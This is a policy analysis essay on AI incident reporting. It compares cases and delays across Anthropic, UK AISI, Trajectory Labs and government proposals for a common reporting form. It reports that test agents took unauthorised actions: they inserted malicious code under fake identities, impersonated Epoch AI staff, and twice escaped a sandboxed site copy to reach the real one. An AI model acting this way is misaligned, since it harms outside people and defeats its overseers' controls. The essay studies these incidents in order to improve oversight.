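Such searches are hard to do thoroughly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January, in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator.

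Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. It published this result on 9 September. Nineteen days later it discovered the police tip, which it considers much less serious. If an authority had asked Anthropic in July, August and September for a complete list of incidents, it would have received a different answer each time, so any shared form would need a way to add to or correct earlier reports.

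### Britain's institute and two private organisations

The fourth case began inside a government body, UK AISI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

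On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute then told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Ten days passed between the agents' first unauthorised action and publication, by far the shortest time of the five cases.

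The institute was running the test itself, so unlike a regulator, it held the logs and didn't have to wait for a developer to come forward. But it had created some of the danger by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It concedes that monitoring built for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Its report also illustrates the counting problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise. The institute catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but says they were a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. Authorities could therefore record anywhere from one to 19 incidents, and could count the visa applications as one incident or 20.

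The last case involved no government. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to get past its security and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organisations published accounts on 13 November, although no regulator required them to. In Neely's view, each was honest because it was certain the other would publish.

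That explanation is plausible here, but this kind of pressure works only when the affected party knows what happened. The Philadelphia police could not have threatened to publish anything before Anthropic contacted them.

After the incident, Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Neely expects regulators to build on private documents like these, much as American workplace law later adopted rules from Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers had funded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. The comparison is weak in one respect, because insurers lost money when a building burned down and so had good reason to want accurate records, while an evaluator often depends on developers for access and income and may lose both if it reports too freely.

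### Would a common form have saved time?

Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. Of the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police, 72 passed before the company found the tip. For the Medicare breach, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before discovery. The visa application from May went unnoticed for about four months. Better monitoring could have shortened these delays, and so could a technical standard that lets websites recognise when a form comes from an AI agent, but no report format could have.

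How soon a company reports an incident after discovering it depends on what it is required and willing to do. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and Anthropic took nine days to tell the police. If both companies had faced a 72-hour deadline like the one New York will introduce in January, and the definition of an incident had covered these events, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic would have had to tell the police by 1 October, six days earlier than it did. New York's actual definition would probably have covered neither event, so its deadline alone would not have required earlier notice.

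It's unclear how much of the 29 days OpenAI took was due to reluctance. The company was working through the results of an enormous review and may have spent some of that time checking them. It also disclosed a breach that Services Australia had apparently not noticed and might never have discovered. But if OpenAI had considered the matter urgent, it would probably have done more than email a public inbox in the middle of the night in Australia.

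A common format could have helped most after that email arrived. If Australia had published a contact for AI incidents, and the sender had reported at the top of a standard form that an AI agent had entered a government system, the report might have immediately reached Services Australia's security operations centre, which works around the clock. Staff would still have needed a day or two to confirm the claim. At best, this would have saved about a week of the three months it took for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office. Most of the saving would have come from having the right address and a rule about whom to tell next, which a country can arrange without an international agreement.

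A reporting form would have made almost no difference in the two American cases, because Anthropic contacted the recipients directly. It would also have made little difference in Britain, where the institute discovered the incident itself.

The stronger argument for a common format is that governments could compare incidents afterwards. In the visa case, an agent moved from a practice form to the real one. Trajectory's agents left a copy of a website for the original. In the four earlier Anthropic incidents, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. All of these were tests that reached real systems when they weren't supposed to, but a reader has to work this out from separate accounts that use different categories. If every report had a field for whether the agent was meant to have access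 to live systems, an official could find the pattern with a simple search.

Published cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often such incidents happen. Four of the five come from two developers and one institute that examined their own logs and chose to publish, and none involves a Chinese developer. A company with poor monitoring or stricter limits on disclosure wouldn't appear. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average because the table excludes incidents that nobody has found yet.

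### The American reporting process

The White House responded to the visa applications through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced earlier in October. The task force said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional" and applied it to all AI companies. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading American developers but cited no statute.

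The statement also didn't define an incident or specify what a report should contain. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of its co-chairs, to design a reporting process. Hoefer describes the planned process as a way for developers to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. If the process is put into use, the form will come from the defence department rather than from CAISSI, the American member of the Network. A defence official may have more reason to make the form secure than to make it easy for foreign civilian agencies to read.

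Companies can already use the voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after that meeting. It sets up channels for developers to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also advises developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what an agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance deals only with agents that overstep their operator's controls, while the task force is also concerned with attacks on models and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Developers could therefore have two overlapping reporting channels in the United States alone.

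NIST had been working on a broader approach since the spring. On 14 May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories. "AI cybersecurity incidents" are attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model. "AI-induced incidents" are cases in which an AI system's use or malfunction causes harm, and the slides suggested that NIST might limit this category to harms to national security and public safety.

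The visa applications would have been hard to fit into either category, because nobody had attacked the model and the applications seem to have harmed no one. The October guidance fits them much better because it doesn't require outside harm. The May definition was only a draft for discussion, but a foreign government that copied it in the summer would have had an outdated American definition by autumn.

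NIST published the workshop's results on 2 November in a report called IR 8621. According to NIST, the report records participants' views on current practice and on gaps in companies' readiness, and identifies the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as a subject for further work. It is therefore a step towards guidance and does not set up a reporting system. The workshop drew on foreign material, including an incident response guide from Japan's AI safety institute, so American guidance may share some ideas with that of other Network members even if nobody negotiates a common text.

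### Proposals from Britain and China

Britain has proposed the most explicit international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, as well as human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the Network, the G20 includes China and India.

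So far the compact is a proposal. Even if every G20 member accepted the principle of disclosure, they would still have to agree on which incidents to disclose, to whom and how quickly. The compact's timing could help, though, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Britain keeps to that order, it can write a common definition into its first AI law instead of amending the law later. Australia could do the same, since its government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

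Chinese statements suggest growing concern about similar incidents. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Chinese rules are therefore more likely to eventually cover agents that overstep their controls. But domestic standards can diverge from foreign ones, and the essay doesn't commit any ministry to exchanging reports.

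### Why governments might share or withhold reports

Security is a good reason for governments to limit sharing, but usually only temporarily. OpenAI's email of 10 September described a weakness that Services Australia hadn't yet confirmed or fixed. If the email had gone to all ten members of the Network that morning, many more people could have leaked or misused the information. Describing a weakness is much less dangerous once an agency has repaired it. Governments could send a short notice immediately with the date, the model and the kind of system affected, and withhold the technical details until the repair is complete.

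Liability is harder to deal with because it doesn't fade when the system is fixed. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. Sharing reports across borders adds to the problem, since a report filed in Washington could become evidence for a fine in Brussels. Companies that expect this may write vaguer reports, so even the government that first receives them would learn less. Authorities could agree to use foreign reports only for prevention, but they would then have to ignore evidence that their own laws might require them to act on.

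Governments also have reputations and industries to protect. The Australian government wanted to control when the public learned about the Medicare breach, and any government whose own systems are involved would probably want the same. The American task force ended its statement on the visa applications by promising that the United States would lead the world in superintelligence. A detailed international record of American models' failures could help foreign competitors and encourage foreign regulators, so the US government has some reason to prefer that reports go only to its own agencies.

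The same few models operate in many countries, and the government best placed to learn about a failure is often not that of the country it harms. An American company's logs held the evidence of a breach in Australia. Evidence about two American companies' models came from a British laboratory, and Anthropic planned to study the transcripts itself. A purely American reporting channel would not have helped Services Australia, and it would have missed the British case unless a developer or the British government chose to report it. Small countries especially need shared information because they have little power to make a foreign developer answer questions.

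These motives favour exchanges between allies, who can trust one another with details of a weakness before it is fixed and are less likely to use a report against each other's companies. The United States and China have much less reason to trust each other, but each could still benefit from a warning that an agent has entered one of its systems. The warning needs only a few agreed fields and a contact who will read it promptly, and neither country would have to hand over full incident reports.
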